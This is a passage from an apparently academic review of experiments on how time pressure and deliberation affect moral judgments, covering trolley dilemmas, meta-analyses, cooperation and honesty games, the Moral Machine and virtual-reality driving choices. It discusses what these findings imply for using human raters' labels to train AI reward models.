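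Haste might also have made some participants careless enough to click at random, which would pull every percentage towards 50%. Nearly three in ten people would have had to click at random to raise the footbridge figure from 15% to 25%. The same amount of random clicking would have lowered the switch figure from 59% to about 56%, but that figure rose to 66%, so carelessness alone doesn't explain the results.

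A small change of wording had a far larger effect than any time limit in these experiments. Most participants read that the injured person in the lifeboat would die in any case. When Tinghög and colleagues removed this detail for some students, acceptance fell from about 70% to about 20%, although the two versions went to different groups of students.

Tinghög and colleagues suggest that people may apply moral rules they worked out long ago, such as "don't do harm" or "save the most lives", as easily in a hurry as at leisure. Most of the important reasoning behind a quick judgment would then have taken place years before the experiment, much as a fast policy trained on reflective labels relies on reflection done before it acts. This explanation would hold for familiar kinds of case and might fail for new ones.

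Smaller studies disagree. Cummins and Cummins, in experiments with 508 people, found fewer utilitarian answers when time was short. Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo argued in 2020 that extreme time pressure brings out utilitarian intuitions. Trémolière and Bonnefon (2014) varied the number of lives at stake. A mental load made people less willing to kill one person to save five, but not less willing to kill one to save 500, and time pressure had a similar effect. Critics of Greene interpret these results differently. The number of lives made a difference only to people who were busy or rushed, which would be odd if weighing numbers took effort.

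### Answering twice

A comparison between groups can hide changes that cancel each other out. Bago and De Neys (2019) avoided this problem by having the same people answer each dilemma twice, first with the answer that came to mind at once and then again after thinking it over. Quinlan and Cohen (2025) summarise the results in *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence*, and their figures leave about 5% for the last row of this table.

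| First answer | Final answer | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | Utilitarian | about 74% |
| Deontological | Utilitarian | about 11% |
| Deontological | Deontological | about 10% |
| Utilitarian | Deontological | about 5% |

About one answer in six changed after reflection. Of the final utilitarian answers, 87.5% had been utilitarian from the start, so most people who accepted the harm had not refused it at first. But as Greene would expect, about half of the initial deontological answers changed, compared with about one in sixteen of the utilitarian ones.

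If a developer used these answers as training data, choosing the first answers over the final ones would change about 16% of the labels but lower the utilitarian share only from about 85% to 79%. Comparing the totals would therefore miss most of the difference. Reflection could also have a larger effect than these figures show, since people may stick to their first answer to seem consistent. The method doesn't show whether the first or the final answer is better.

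People who refuse at once may still notice what speaks for the other side. Białek and De Neys (2017), in *Dual processes and moral conflict*, tested this by comparing three versions of dual-process theory:

- In a serial model, people start with intuition alone and may deliberate later, so someone who simply refuses never considers the greater number of lives.
- In a parallel model, intuition and deliberation start together, and deliberation makes people aware of the numbers.
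- In a hybrid model, the rule against harm and the appeal of saving more people both arrive as intuitions.

The participants (261 in the first of three studies) judged ordinary dilemmas and reversed ones, in which they could kill five people to save one. Moral rules and counting lives both forbid the reversed action, so the two don't conflict. While deciding, participants had to remember a pattern of dots that was either simple or complicated enough to hinder deliberation. People who refused to kill were less confident in the ordinary dilemmas than in the reversed ones, and the complicated pattern did not remove this difference. They seem to have sensed the case for saving more people without having to reason about it, as in the hybrid model.

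A person who quickly answers "no" can therefore have some awareness of the case for "yes", though a label that records only the verdict won't show it.

Under the hybrid model, haste or distraction could also shift judgments in either direction, depending on which intuition is stronger. In *Does Cognitive Load Influence Moral Judgments?* (Zheng, Wang and Tian, 2025), 102 university students judged standard dilemmas and versions in which a friend was about to sacrifice one person to save five and the student could intervene. In the versions with a friend, the utilitarian choice is to do nothing. A heavy memory load made students more utilitarian in the standard dilemmas but had no effect in the versions with a friend. Zheng and colleagues think that deliberation makes people worry about their responsibility for the harm they cause, and that the memory load interrupts this worry. This is nearly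 the opposite of Greene's account, in which deliberation helps people accept the harm.

A model that allows time pressure to raise, lower or leave unchanged the number of utilitarian answers is hard to refute unless researchers measure the strength of both intuitions beforehand.

### Slow answers and hard questions

Some of the early evidence for Greene's account came from how long people took to answer without a time limit. In the 2001 study, people who accepted the harm in personal dilemmas answered more slowly than people who rejected it. Greene and colleagues took the delay as a sign that people had to overcome emotional interference.

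Baron and Gürçay object that people may take longer because they find the question hard. Suppose that 110 people consider the footbridge dilemma. For 90 of them the answer is obviously no, and they give it in 4 seconds. The other 20 are torn, take 8 seconds and split evenly between yes and no. The 10 people who say yes then take an average of 8 seconds, while the 100 who say no take an average of 4.4 seconds. This difference appears even though nobody overrides a first reaction, and the torn people who say no take as long as those who say yes.

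To separate the two explanations, Baron and colleagues used a Rasch model, a tool from educational testing that places people and questions on one scale. If θ is a person's inclination to give utilitarian answers and *b* is how strongly a dilemma discourages them, the probability of a utilitarian answer is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − *b*)).

When θ equals *b*, the two answers are equally likely, so the choice should be hardest. Utilitarian answers should still be slower than deontological ones at this point if they require an extra step of correction, but the two should be equally slow if the delay comes only from difficulty. In their 2012 study, Baron and colleagues found no difference in speed at this point. Baron and Gürçay then reanalysed 26 experiments that had recorded response times, and found that a person's speed did not reliably predict which answer they gave.

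McGuire and colleagues had already found in 2009 that the pattern in Greene's 2001 data disappeared when they left out the few dilemmas in which fewer than 5% of people accepted the proposed action. Greene largely accepted the point, but replied that the important contrast was now between utilitarian and deontological judgments, not between personal and impersonal dilemmas. Later work concentrated on cases with strong conflict.

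These reanalyses undermine the inference that someone who answers slowly has corrected an intuition. They are less relevant to experiments in which the researcher sets a deadline, because a deadline could change some verdicts even if utilitarian and deontological answers take equally long when people choose their own pace.

### The critique of 2025

Quinlan and Cohen question whether "utilitarian" and "deontological" are sensible names for the answers. They argue that inferring a kind of reasoning from a yes or a no requires three untested assumptions: that people use only these two kinds of reasoning, that each kind always leads to the same answer, and that nobody makes a mistake. If half of a group says yes, the group may contain equal numbers of utilitarian and deontological reasoners, but its members may also be answering at random. Five professional philosophers examined a widely used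 set of dilemmas and found a choice between a utilitarian and a deontological option in only 45% of the impersonal dilemmas and 48% of the personal ones.

Quinlan and Cohen also doubt the evidence from brain imaging. The 2001 study compared types of dilemma and did not show that accepting and refusing harm use different parts of the brain. Several of the regions involved are active in many kinds of task, so activity in them doesn't reveal whether someone is having an emotion or working something out. The evidence from patients is also disputed. Six people with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area behind the forehead, accepted more harm in cases like the footbridge. Critics saw this as a problem for Greene, who replied that the damage had weakened the patients' emotional reaction, leaving less to override.

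Quinlan and Cohen instead offer psychological value theory, which Cohen helped develop. It holds that people facing a dilemma just try to pick the option they value more. Their sense of each option's value fluctuates, and they gather noisy evidence until it reaches one of two thresholds, as in the drift-diffusion model that psychologists use for many simple choices. A bias towards inaction explains why people are reluctant to push the stranger. Quinlan and Cohen report that the theory accounts for more than 90% of the variation in choices and decision times in its experiments.

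In models of this kind, people in a hurry usually settle for less evidence, so an initial bias has more influence. That would make hurried people refuse more often in cases like the footbridge, which is also what Greene predicts. Suter and Hertwig's result could therefore come from one process or two. Tinghög and colleagues found more pushing under time pressure in the footbridge case, which neither explanation easily accounts for.

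The critique is strongest against claims about mental processes. It weakens the comparison between hurried and unhurried answers less, because the two groups said yes and no at different rates whatever the answers are called. Quinlan and Cohen also acknowledge that supporters of the dual-process account describe it with more nuance than the three assumptions suggest. For training data, a developer mainly needs to know whether more time changes the verdict and in which cases, and can measure both without knowing how many mental processes the rater uses.

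### What people think about

More time lets people think more about a moral judgment, but they can use it in different ways. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One’s Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, changed what people thought about without giving them more or less time. They also avoided a flaw in trolley cases, where saving more people always requires action, so a person who dislikes intervening will look deontological even if they aren't following a moral rule.

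Each of their 12 scenarios had four versions. In two of them, the action would break a rule against causing harm, and in the other two it would prevent harm, as a moral rule requires. Within each pair, acting did more good than damage in one version and more damage than good in the other. From a group's answers, a statistical model called CNI estimates sensitivity to consequences (*C*), sensitivity to moral norms (*N*) and a general preference for doing nothing (*I*). In trolley-like versions, the probability that someone accepts the harm is

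*C* + (1 − *C*)(1 − *N*)(1 − *I*).

The first term covers answers that consequences determine, and the second covers answers that neither consequences nor norms determine, when the person leans towards acting.

In the third and largest experiment, 503 people judged all 48 cases. One group trusted its gut reactions, another took a moment to think about those reactions, and the third thought about reasons that would justify its answers. All three groups spent about 22 minutes in total. Sensitivity to norms was 0.61 in the first group, 0.59 in the second and 0.67 in the third, while sensitivity to consequences hardly differed. Two earlier experiments, with 165 and 249 people, also found that thinking about reasons increased sensitivity to norms.

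Looking for reasons made people pay more attention to rules about harm. It did not raise *C*, as it should have if reflection mainly led people to count lives. With the figures from the third experiment, the formula gives a 40% chance of accepting a trolley-like harm after a gut reaction and 35% after thinking about reasons. A shift this small is easy to miss in a standard trolley study, and a direct comparison of those answers found no statistically reliable difference.

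The effect shrank but did not disappear when Ng and colleagues left out some doubtful scenarios. They had no direct check on what participants were thinking. Participants who looked for reasons expected to explain themselves later, and may have chosen answers that other people would approve of. Quinlan and Cohen add that the CNI model still assumes that anyone guided by norms or consequences applies them without error. Even so, a rater who has to justify a verdict may give a different one from a rater who spends just as long on it without having to explain.

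In *Time pressure and deliberation affect moral punishment*, Philippsen, Mieth and colleagues (2024) used small amounts of real money instead of imagined deaths. Participants played 20 rounds of a game against programmed partners. If both players cooperated, each gained 10 cents. If only one cooperated, the defector gained 20 cents and the cooperator lost 10. Participants could then punish their partner by paying a few cents to take away ten times as much. Philippsen and colleagues call it moral punishment when a cooperator punishes a defector.

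In the first experiment, with 206 people, a 5-second limit reduced moral punishment. It also made people more likely to punish partners who had cooperated while they themselves had defected, and to punish regardless of what anyone had done. The median time for the punishment decision was only about a second shorter with the limit (2.4 seconds) than without it (3.5 seconds). In the second experiment, with 508 people, a 30-second pause for thought increased moral punishment.

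The third experiment gave all 527 participants the 30-second pause. Some had to consider whether punishing would benefit them, and others whether the partner had been fair. Those who thought about fairness punished defectors more. The effects in all three experiments were small, but the third shows that people who reflect for the same time can behave differently depending on what they think about. A developer who gives raters more time also has to decide what to ask them to consider.

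The increase in indiscriminate punishment suggests that haste may also make people less consistent without changing their values. Inconsistency and a shift in values call for different remedies, because averaging over many raters can remove random errors but not a shift that the raters share.

Time pressure doesn't change every decision about money. Tinghög and colleagues also let participants keep a small sum or donate it to a well-known charity. People who had at most 7 seconds to decide donated in 44.1% of cases, and those who had to wait at least 7 seconds donated in 46.3%, a difference that chance could easily produce.

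### Reading, dropping out and acting

Some experiments include reading time in the time limit and others don't. The students in Suter and Hertwig's experiment spent about 27 seconds reading a dilemma before the 8-second clock started, and could begin to form an opinion as they read. This may be why they needed less than 3 seconds to answer. Tinghög and colleagues put the whole dilemma on one screen and apparently included reading in the 35 seconds, so slow readers would have had almost no time left to think, while fast readers would have been under little pressure. In both experiments, people had far longer than a driver with an obstacle ahead. Virtual-reality studies come closer to that situation.

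Time pressure can also change what people understand. Someone who skims the footbridge dilemma may take in "one dies, five live" and miss what pushing the stranger involves. That person would be more likely to say yes, as Tinghög and colleagues' hurried participants were, without having a utilitarian intuition about pushing. A comprehension test after each dilemma would help to distinguish misreading from intuition. In a separate experiment, Tinghög and colleagues checked whether time pressure made people more intuitive, using a choice between two bowls of jellybeans. About a third of hurried people chose the tempting wrong bowl, compared with 18% of those who had to wait. But the limit there was 7 seconds, so the result doesn't establish that 35 seconds was short enough to prevent deliberation about a trolley dilemma.

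Tinghög and colleagues compared people who had to hurry with people who had to wait, and had no group that answered at its own pace. When the two groups differ, as in the footbridge case, either the hurry or the forced wait may have caused the difference.

Some participants never give a usable answer. Tinghög and colleagues' percentages imply that about 20 of the 543 hurried people failed to answer each dilemma. That is too few to explain the footbridge result, because even if all of them had refused to push, the hurried group's acceptance rate would still have been 24%. Long waits may also drive people away. In Philippsen and colleagues' third experiment, where everyone faced 20 half-minute pauses, 124 of the 698 people who started dropped out early. Those who stayed may have been unusually patient, and a company that pays raters to deliberate might lose its impatient raters in the same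 way.

Most of these experiments also ask what people think is right, or what they would do, which may differ from what they actually do. In 2018, Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets told participants that five mice in a cage would receive a painful but harmless shock in 20 seconds, and that pressing a button would send it to a single mouse in another cage instead. 16% of them let the shock go to the five mice, while 34% of people who only read about the situation said they would. Participants' answers to earlier questionnaires about moral dilemmas didn't predict who would press the real button.

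## Meta-analyses of speed and moral choice

Individual experiments on hurried moral judgment disagree, and many are too small to settle the question. A meta-analysis puts the results of many experiments on one scale and averages them, usually giving more weight to the more precise ones. In two recent meta-analyses of moral dilemmas, the estimated average effect of quick, intuitive thinking is very small. One reads as a null result and the other as a positive finding, although their estimates are nearly the same size.

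### Sixty-eight studies of sacrificial dilemmas

*The effect of cognitive load, ego depletion, induction and time restriction* (Rehren, 2024) collects English-language studies in which researchers tried to change how much adults deliberated about a sacrificial dilemma. The researchers set time limits, made people wait, gave them a second task, told them to think carefully or trust their gut, or tired them beforehand with stress, lost sleep or a taxing exercise. Rehren counted only judgments about what someone should do or whether an act is acceptable, and excluded studies that asked what participants themselves would do. This suits the comparison with raters, who also judge an action without having to take it.

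The final set contained 44 articles covering 68 studies and 14,003 people. Rehren expressed each effect as Hedges' *g*, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how widely individual answers vary) and corrected for small samples. By convention, a *g* of 0.2 is small. Positive values mean that people who deliberated more gave more utilitarian answers, as Greene's account predicts.

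The average effect was *g* = 0.06 (95% confidence interval 0.00 to 0.12). The p-value was 0.057, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. If deliberation made no difference on average, chance would produce a result at least this far from zero about 6% of the time. Rehren couldn't calculate an effect for four more studies. None of them had reported a significant effect, so including them would probably have lowered the average a little.

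Of the 109 effects, 33 came from time limits and forced delays. Their average didn't differ reliably from zero, and neither did the averages for mental load, instructions or fatigue. Only the studies that combined several methods showed a reliable effect, and it was in the opposite direction from Greene's prediction (*g* = −0.09). Most of them paired a time limit or delay with instructions to think fast or carefully, which ought to work better than either alone. Four of these studies, with more than 2,200 people in total, came from Rosas and Aguilar-Pardo, whose findings on extreme time pressure may explain part of the reversal.

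The average was 0.05 (−0.04 to 0.14) in studies that followed Greene's recommendation to use only personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge, that divide opinion. This result addresses a possible objection from defenders of his account, that the overall average mixes good tests with poor ones. Eight articles also used reversed dilemmas to separate concern for consequences from concern for rules. In those, deliberation raised concern for consequences by 0.11 (−0.01 to 0.23). Neither result reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance.

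The researchers may have failed to change how people thought. Studies that reported a successful check on this had an average effect of 0.11 (0.01 to 0.21), which didn't differ reliably from the average in the other studies. The most common check only compared response times, so it could show that people took longer but not that they thought harder. Rehren replies that if the methods didn't work, the studies are uninformative and can't support Greene either. The objection that many of the studies are small and few were registered in advance would also weaken the case for Greene's account, because much of the evidence for it comes from these studies.

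Students showed a small effect (0.15), while online workers, who have more in common with paid raters, showed no reliable effect. The effect was also 0.15 in European samples, larger than in North American ones. Rehren knows of no version of Greene's theory that predicts either pattern, and comparing this many subgroups is likely to produce some differences by chance.

### Missing studies

Researchers and journals tend to favour striking results, and this publication bias can make published studies exaggerate an effect. Small studies' results vary a lot by chance, so a complete literature should include some that overestimate the effect and some that underestimate it. Rehren found almost no small published studies with results that went against Greene. Egger's test, which checks whether less precise studies report systematically different effects, also showed this asymmetry (p = 0.001).

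Rehren applied two corrections. The first, trim-and-fill, adds hypothetical results to the side where they seem to be missing until the pattern is symmetrical. It added 17, and the average fell to −0.02 (−0.09 to 0.05). The second, PET-PEESE, models how effects change with a study's imprecision and estimates the effect in a perfectly precise study. This estimate was −0.11 (−0.20 to −0.02), which would mean deliberation makes people slightly less utilitarian. But PET-PEESE tends to overcorrect, so Rehren considers it safer to conclude there is no average effect.

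The 12 effects from theses and other work outside peer-reviewed journals averaged −0.05, against 0.08 for the 97 peer-reviewed effects. This difference also suggests publication bias, although 12 effects are too few for a firm comparison. Small studies could also report larger effects without publication bias, for example if they used students more often and students respond more to these methods.

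### An odds ratio of 1.18

Fahrenwaldt, Olsen and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive deontology?*, gathered 731 effects from 139 studies in 80 reports. They found a small effect in the direction Greene predicts, with an odds ratio of 1.18 (1.10 to 1.26). This means that the odds of a deontological answer (the probability that people give one divided by the probability that they don't) are 18% higher when people rely more on intuition. Rahal (2025), one of the researchers, summed up the findings as "It's complicated" when announcing the paper online, and gave the p-value as below 0.0001.

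To compare this with Rehren's result, both have to be on the same scale. A standard formula turns an odds ratio (OR) into a standardized difference *d*, which is the same kind of measure as *g*:

*d* = ln(OR) × √3/π ≈ 0.55 × ln(OR).

The formula assumes that each yes or no reflects an underlying leaning that varies between people along a bell-shaped (logistic) curve. The natural logarithm of 1.18 is about 0.166, so *d* is about 0.09, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.13. Rehren's interval is 0.00 to 0.12, so the two intervals overlap for most of their length.

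If half of the people who deliberate refuse to sacrifice someone, an odds ratio of 1.18 means that 54% of people who rely on intuition would refuse. Rehren's average would give about 53%. The change is smaller where most people already agree. If 85% refuse after deliberating, as in Tinghög and colleagues' footbridge case, an odds ratio of 1.18 raises the refusal rate to only 87%.

The second estimate is statistically significant mainly because it is more precise, though it is also slightly larger. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues used twice as many studies and took about five effects from each, compared with fewer than two in Rehren's analysis. Rehren included only four types of methods and only judgments about what is right or acceptable, and nearly nine in ten of the effects came from peer-reviewed work. Fahrenwaldt and colleagues looked more broadly at dilemmas in which following a rule conflicts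 with the greater good, and also searched for unpublished work. Such a search reduces publication bias but can't guarantee finding every abandoned study. Because the effect is so small, even a modest remaining bias could account for much of it.

Suter and Hertwig's result for lifeboat-type dilemmas (52% refusals against 31%) corresponds to a *d* of about 0.49, more than five times the larger of the two averages. A developer who had read only their paper would expect a much larger effect from extra time than the whole literature supports.

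Wording appears to matter more than speed. *Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) pooled experiments that described the same outcome in positive or negative terms, such as lives saved or lives lost. The average difference was 0.50, or 0.22 after a correction for publication bias. If a question is badly worded, developers may gain more from rewriting it than from paying raters to take longer over it.

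### Lying for money

Speed has a clearer effect on honesty, at least in some circumstances. In a typical experiment, people roll a die in private and earn more if they report a higher number. *Intuitive Honesty Versus Dishonesty* (Köbis, Verschuere and colleagues, 2019) pooled studies that made people rely more on intuition in such tasks. One analysis covered how many people lied (12,711 participants), and another covered how much they lied (6,473 participants).

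The effect depended on whom the lie harmed. When the victim was abstract, such as a research budget, intuition made lying more common. The log odds ratio was 0.38, equivalent to an odds ratio of about 1.46 and a standardized difference of 0.21. If half of people would lie after deliberating, about 59% would lie when relying on intuition. Intuition also led people to tell bigger lies (*g* = 0.26). When the lie hurt a concrete person, intuition had no significant effect on how often people lied or how big their lies were.

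Köbis and colleagues suggest that two quick reactions may cancel out when the victim is concrete. People are tempted to lie because it pays, but they are also quick to avoid hurting someone they can picture. The evidence for this possible explanation is uneven, because the studies were not evenly divided between abstract and concrete victims and their results varied widely.

These participants chose whether to lie for their own gain, but nobody asked them whether lying was wrong. Someone who lies in a hurry might still rate a chatbot's dishonest answer as bad. The finding therefore applies more to snap labels from recorded behaviour than to raters' judgments of what other people or models do.

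### Cooperation and the six unusual experiments

Research on cooperation shows that a pooled estimate can depend heavily on a few studies. The experiments often use a public goods game, in which each player decides how much money to put into a common pot. The experimenter increases the pot and divides it equally among the players, so the group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by keeping their own money.

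David Rand's social heuristics hypothesis predicts that intuition makes people more generous in such games. In daily life people meet again and can punish cheats, so cooperating usually benefits them and becomes a habit. Deliberation lets them notice that a one-off game has no such consequences. Rand (2016), in *Cooperation, Fast and Slow*, pooled 67 studies with 17,647 people and found support for the hypothesis, with no sign of publication bias in three tests. In the main estimate, which excluded people who had disobeyed instructions such as the time limit, cooperation was about 6 percentage points higher under intuition. With those people included, it was about 4 points higher.

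Kvarven, Strømland and colleagues (2020), in *The intuitive cooperation hypothesis revisited*, repeated the meta-analysis with 82 experiments and 29,315 people. Twenty-one of the experiments came from a large joint replication of Rand's best-known time-pressure study, and that replication had found no effect. The new average increase in cooperation was 2.19 percentage points, but it depended on six experiments in which researchers told people to rely on emotion over reason, which raised cooperation by about 15 points. Without those six, the average was 1 point, which chance could explain, and most of the disagreement between studies disappeared. Time pressure alone raised cooperation by about 0.6 points, which chance could also explain.

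Kvarven and colleagues think participants may have taken the advice to use their heart as a hint to be nice. If so, the six experiments measured obedience rather than intuition. Rating guidelines could cause the same problem, since a rater told to go with a gut feeling may try to guess which feeling the employer wants.

Rand answered an early version of this analysis with a new meta-analysis. He argued that Kvarven and colleagues had missed the effect because they left out games in which players move in turn, and that experiments would show larger effects if more participants understood the game and obeyed the time limit. Kvarven and colleagues added the missing games and still found no reliable effect without the emotional instructions. Studies in which more participants obeyed the time limit did not show reliably larger effects either.

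An effect does appear when the analysis includes only people who followed the time instructions. But excluding everyone else may leave two groups that are no longer comparable, because people who manage to answer within ten seconds may differ from people who manage to wait that long. Developers who discard labels that arrived too quickly or too slowly face the same problem.

If the true effect of intuition on cooperation is 1 percentage point, a single experiment would need about 50,000 people to have an 80% chance of detecting it. A typical experiment has a few hundred, so a significant effect found in one is probably an overestimate.

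The average effect is similarly small for generosity without any prospect of a return. *Altruism, fast and slow?* (Fromell, Nosenzo and Owens, 2018) pooled 22 studies with more than 12,000 people and found an overall effect very close to zero. Kvarven and colleagues note that this analysis found intuition made men less generous and had no effect on women, whereas Rand and colleagues had earlier found that it made women more generous and had no effect on men. A difference between the sexes might still exist, but two meta-analyses that disagree this much are weak evidence for it.

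In a later and broader review, *The Dual-Process Approach to Human Sociality*, Capraro (2024) tried to fit the evidence on cooperation, altruism, truth telling, reciprocity and deontology into one framework. Capraro proposes that intuition favours habits connected with self-preservation. People thinking intuitively avoid being harmed, avoid harming others (especially when they might get hurt themselves), and dislike ending up with less than others. This could explain why haste makes people a little less willing to push a stranger and more willing to take money from a research budget. Because Capraro built the framework around existing results, it still needs to be tested on new ones.

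The table shows the main estimates on one scale. For cooperation, it uses the standard deviation of 40 percentage points that Kvarven and colleagues assumed.

| Effect | Standardized difference | A rate of 50% would become |
|---|---|---|
| Intuition on refusing harm (Rehren) | 0.06 | 53% |
| Intuition on refusing harm (Fahrenwaldt and colleagues) | 0.09 | 54% |
| Intuition on lying, abstract victim (Köbis and colleagues) | 0.21 | 59% |
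| Intuition on cooperating, all studies (Kvarven and colleagues) | 0.05 | 52% |
| Intuition on cooperating, without the emotional instructions (Kvarven and colleagues) | 0.03 | 51% |
| Wording on moral judgment, corrected for bias (McDonald and colleagues) | 0.22 | 60% |

### What a small average can hide

Many individual answers can change while a group's average stays the same, so the averages in the first two rows don't justify concluding that a developer can hurry raters through moral questions and get nearly the same labels.

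Sampling error accounted for only about 17% of the variation among effects in Rehren's data. Differences between studies explained another 2%, and the remaining 81% came from differences between effects within the same study, for example between one set of dilemmas and another.

The confidence interval implies a standard error of about 0.03 for the average of 109 effects, which allows a rough estimate of their spread. If the effects had equal weight and were independent, their variance would be about 109 × 0.03², or 0.10. About 83% of that is real variation, so the true effects would have a standard deviation of about 0.29. If they followed a bell curve centred on 0.06, about two in five would run against Greene's prediction, and about half would be at least 0.2 in either direction. An effect of 0.2 moves a 50% rate to 59%. The assumptions are crude, since effects from one study often share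 participants, but the calculation shows that a tiny average is compatible with sizeable effects in many cases.

In Zheng and colleagues' study, a memory load changed answers to the standard dilemmas but not to those involving a friend. It had no reliable effect when all the dilemmas were analyzed together (p = 0.37).

The effects of carelessness could cancel out in a similar way. Suppose hurry makes one rater in five click at random. The share of raters who accept the harm would rise from 15% to 22% in one dilemma and fall from 85% to 78% in another. The average over both dilemmas would stay at 50%, but a tenth of the labels would differ from what the same raters would have given with more time.

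Most of the experiments test different people in each condition, so they can't show how many would have answered differently in the other. Rehren's data includes 86 effects from such comparisons and 23 from studies that tested the same people under both conditions. If a share *a* of people switch from accepting to refusing when hurried, and a share *b* switch the other way, a comparison between groups measures only *a* − *b*, while the share of labels that change is *a* + *b*. With refusal rates of 50% and 54%, that share could be anything from 4% to 96%. Neither extreme is likely, but Bago and De Neys's experiment, in which people answered twice, showed that *a* + *b* can be well above the difference between the totals.

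Even with exact values for *a* and *b*, a developer wouldn't know how firmly people held either answer. Quinlan and Cohen's objection about even splits applies here too. Suppose deliberating raters split evenly because half firmly reject the act and half firmly accept it, while hurried raters split evenly because they are guessing. A meta-analysis would record an effect of zero. A reward model trained on the deliberating raters' labels could learn that people disagree, and might learn who disagrees if it had information about the raters. It would learn only noise from the hurried raters' labels. To tell the two kinds of split apart, researchers would have to give the same people the same dilemmas more than once at each speed and see how often they repeat their answers.

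## Driving dilemmas decided in seconds and on paper

When hurried and unhurried people give the same average answer, they may have made the same choices, or differences between their choices may have cancelled out. Driving dilemmas help to tell these possibilities apart because researchers have put similar choices to millions of people with no time limit and to smaller groups in virtual cars, some of whom had one second to choose.

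### Forty million unhurried choices

The largest collection of unhurried driving judgments comes from an online game, the Moral Machine. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million decisions from people in 233 countries and territories. The player sees two pictures of what a self-driving car with failed brakes could do. The car kills one group if it stays on course and another if it swerves. Each group has one to five characters of 20 types, including babies, doctors, criminals and dogs. Players click on the outcome they think is better in each of 13 dilemmas. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

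The players' choices are reflective labels only in the sense that players had as long as they liked to deliberate, which they didn't necessarily do. The website records how long each answer takes. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) examined these times for 1,727 American players and found that answers were slower when choices were harder for the model to predict. They discarded answers that took more than two minutes, because players could walk away and come back, and they don't report an average time.

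The players were also self-selected. According to *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025), most of those who gave their details were under 30, and men outnumbered women.

Researchers soon built policies from the clicks. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) used about 18 million of the comparisons to estimate the values of 1.3 million players, and combined those values into a system that can choose between outcomes in real time. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026) still uses the data, with one set of moral weights for each country.

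Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019), in *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, tested how well a model can predict such choices, using the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. Their simplest model gives each type of character a weight and adds up the weights on each side, and the side with the higher total is more likely to survive. A second model uses only two rules, which penalise swerving and people who cross illegally.

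| Model | Choices predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Two rules only | 63.0% |
| Character weights only | 71.9% |
| Weights and two rules | 75.6% |
| Weights and many more rules | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |
| Most common answer to each dilemma | 80.4% |

The last row is roughly an upper limit, since players disagree and a model given only the dilemma can't predict both sides of a disagreement. It is slightly too high, because Agrawal and colleagues calculated it on the same data they used to find the most common answers. A computer can add up weights in almost no time, so a fast policy can reproduce these unhurried choices nearly as well as a slow one could. The game makes this easier by giving the model an exact list of who is on the road, which a real car has to work out from its sensors.

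Data collected without time pressure can also contain odd results. In one dilemma, 99.4% of 649 players chose to kill four humans instead of a dog and three cats. In 44 similar dilemmas, 11% to 26% chose to kill the humans. Agrawal and colleagues treat the exception as noise, and their neural network, trained on the whole dataset, predicted 17% for that dilemma. A follow-up experiment with new participants confirmed another surprising result, that players gave criminals less protection than other humans when the alternative was to kill an animal. A policy that fits the labels well will learn this preference too, whether or not its developers approve.

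### Four seconds or one

In *Using Virtual Reality to Assess Ethical Decisions in Road Traffic Scenarios*, Sütfeld, Gast and colleagues (2017) had 105 people wear a headset and drive a virtual car. They drove down a suburban road until two obstacles came out of the fog, one in each lane. They couldn't brake, only change lanes with the arrow keys, so they had to choose which obstacle to hit. The obstacles included objects, animals, people and groups, and sometimes one lane was empty. Each person had four seconds to choose in nine of the trials and one second in another nine.

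The researchers then fitted a "value-of-life" model, which gives each obstacle a value and predicts the choice from the difference between the two obstacles' values. When participants had four seconds to decide, for example, a boy had a value of 2.76 and a man 2.12, which gives the boy a 65.5% chance of being spared.

| | Four seconds | One second |
|---|---|---|
| Hit an obstacle when the other lane was empty | 2.8% | 12.0% |
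| Choices the model predicted correctly | 91.6% | 80.8% |
| Range of the obstacles' values | 100% | 50% |
| Lane changes per trial | 0.82 | 1.04 |

The first row is the clearest measure of error, because presumably nobody wanted to hit something when the other lane was free. Drivers changed lanes more often with one second than with four, so they weren't simply freezing. Sütfeld and colleagues conclude that time pressure made choices less consistent, but they couldn't tell whether the drivers' moral judgments had become less clear-cut or the drivers had made more mistakes.

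### Less consistent or differently minded

One formula can express both possibilities. Let Δ be how much more people value the obstacle in the left lane than the one in the right, and let β be how reliably they act on that difference. The probability that they spare the obstacle on the left is

1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)).

A shift in preference changes Δ and can turn a 60% majority for sparing one obstacle into a 60% majority for sparing the other. A loss of consistency lowers β, which moves every percentage closer to 50% but never past it, so the order of people's preferences stays the same.

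Simple slips have much the same effect. Suppose that a driver who slips ends up in the opposite lane from the one intended, and that this happens in a share *e* of trials. If a model predicts the intended choice with accuracy *a*, it will predict the actual choice with accuracy

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

When drivers had four seconds, the slip rate *e* was 2.8% and the model was right 91.6% of the time, so *a* is about 94%. If the drivers' intentions stayed just as predictable with one second and only the slip rate rose, to 12%, accuracy would fall to 83.5%. It actually fell to 80.8%, so slips alone could explain about three quarters of the drop. The rest may be chance, because each condition had only about 100 trials with an empty lane, and the two slip rates come from roughly three and twelve mistakes.

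Slips would also shrink the range of values. If drivers intended to spare one obstacle over another 99% of the time, they would do so in 96% of trials at the lower slip rate and 87% at the higher one. On the model's value scale, the gap between the two obstacles would be about 40% smaller at the higher rate than at the lower one, not far from the halving that Sütfeld and colleagues found.

The difference matters for training data. A policy that copied the one-second drivers perfectly would hit an obstacle beside an empty lane about 12% of the time. If slips are independent, the majority choice of five such drivers would be wrong only 1.4% of the time, less often than a single driver with four seconds. But a majority vote wouldn't correct a shift in preference that most of the drivers shared.

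There were weak hints of such a shift. When a man was in one lane and a woman in the other, drivers with four seconds hit the man in four out of five cases, while drivers with one second hit him in three out of seven. Chance could easily produce that difference in 12 trials. When the obstacles were similar in value, drivers with four seconds also tended slightly to stay in their lane, but drivers with one second did not.

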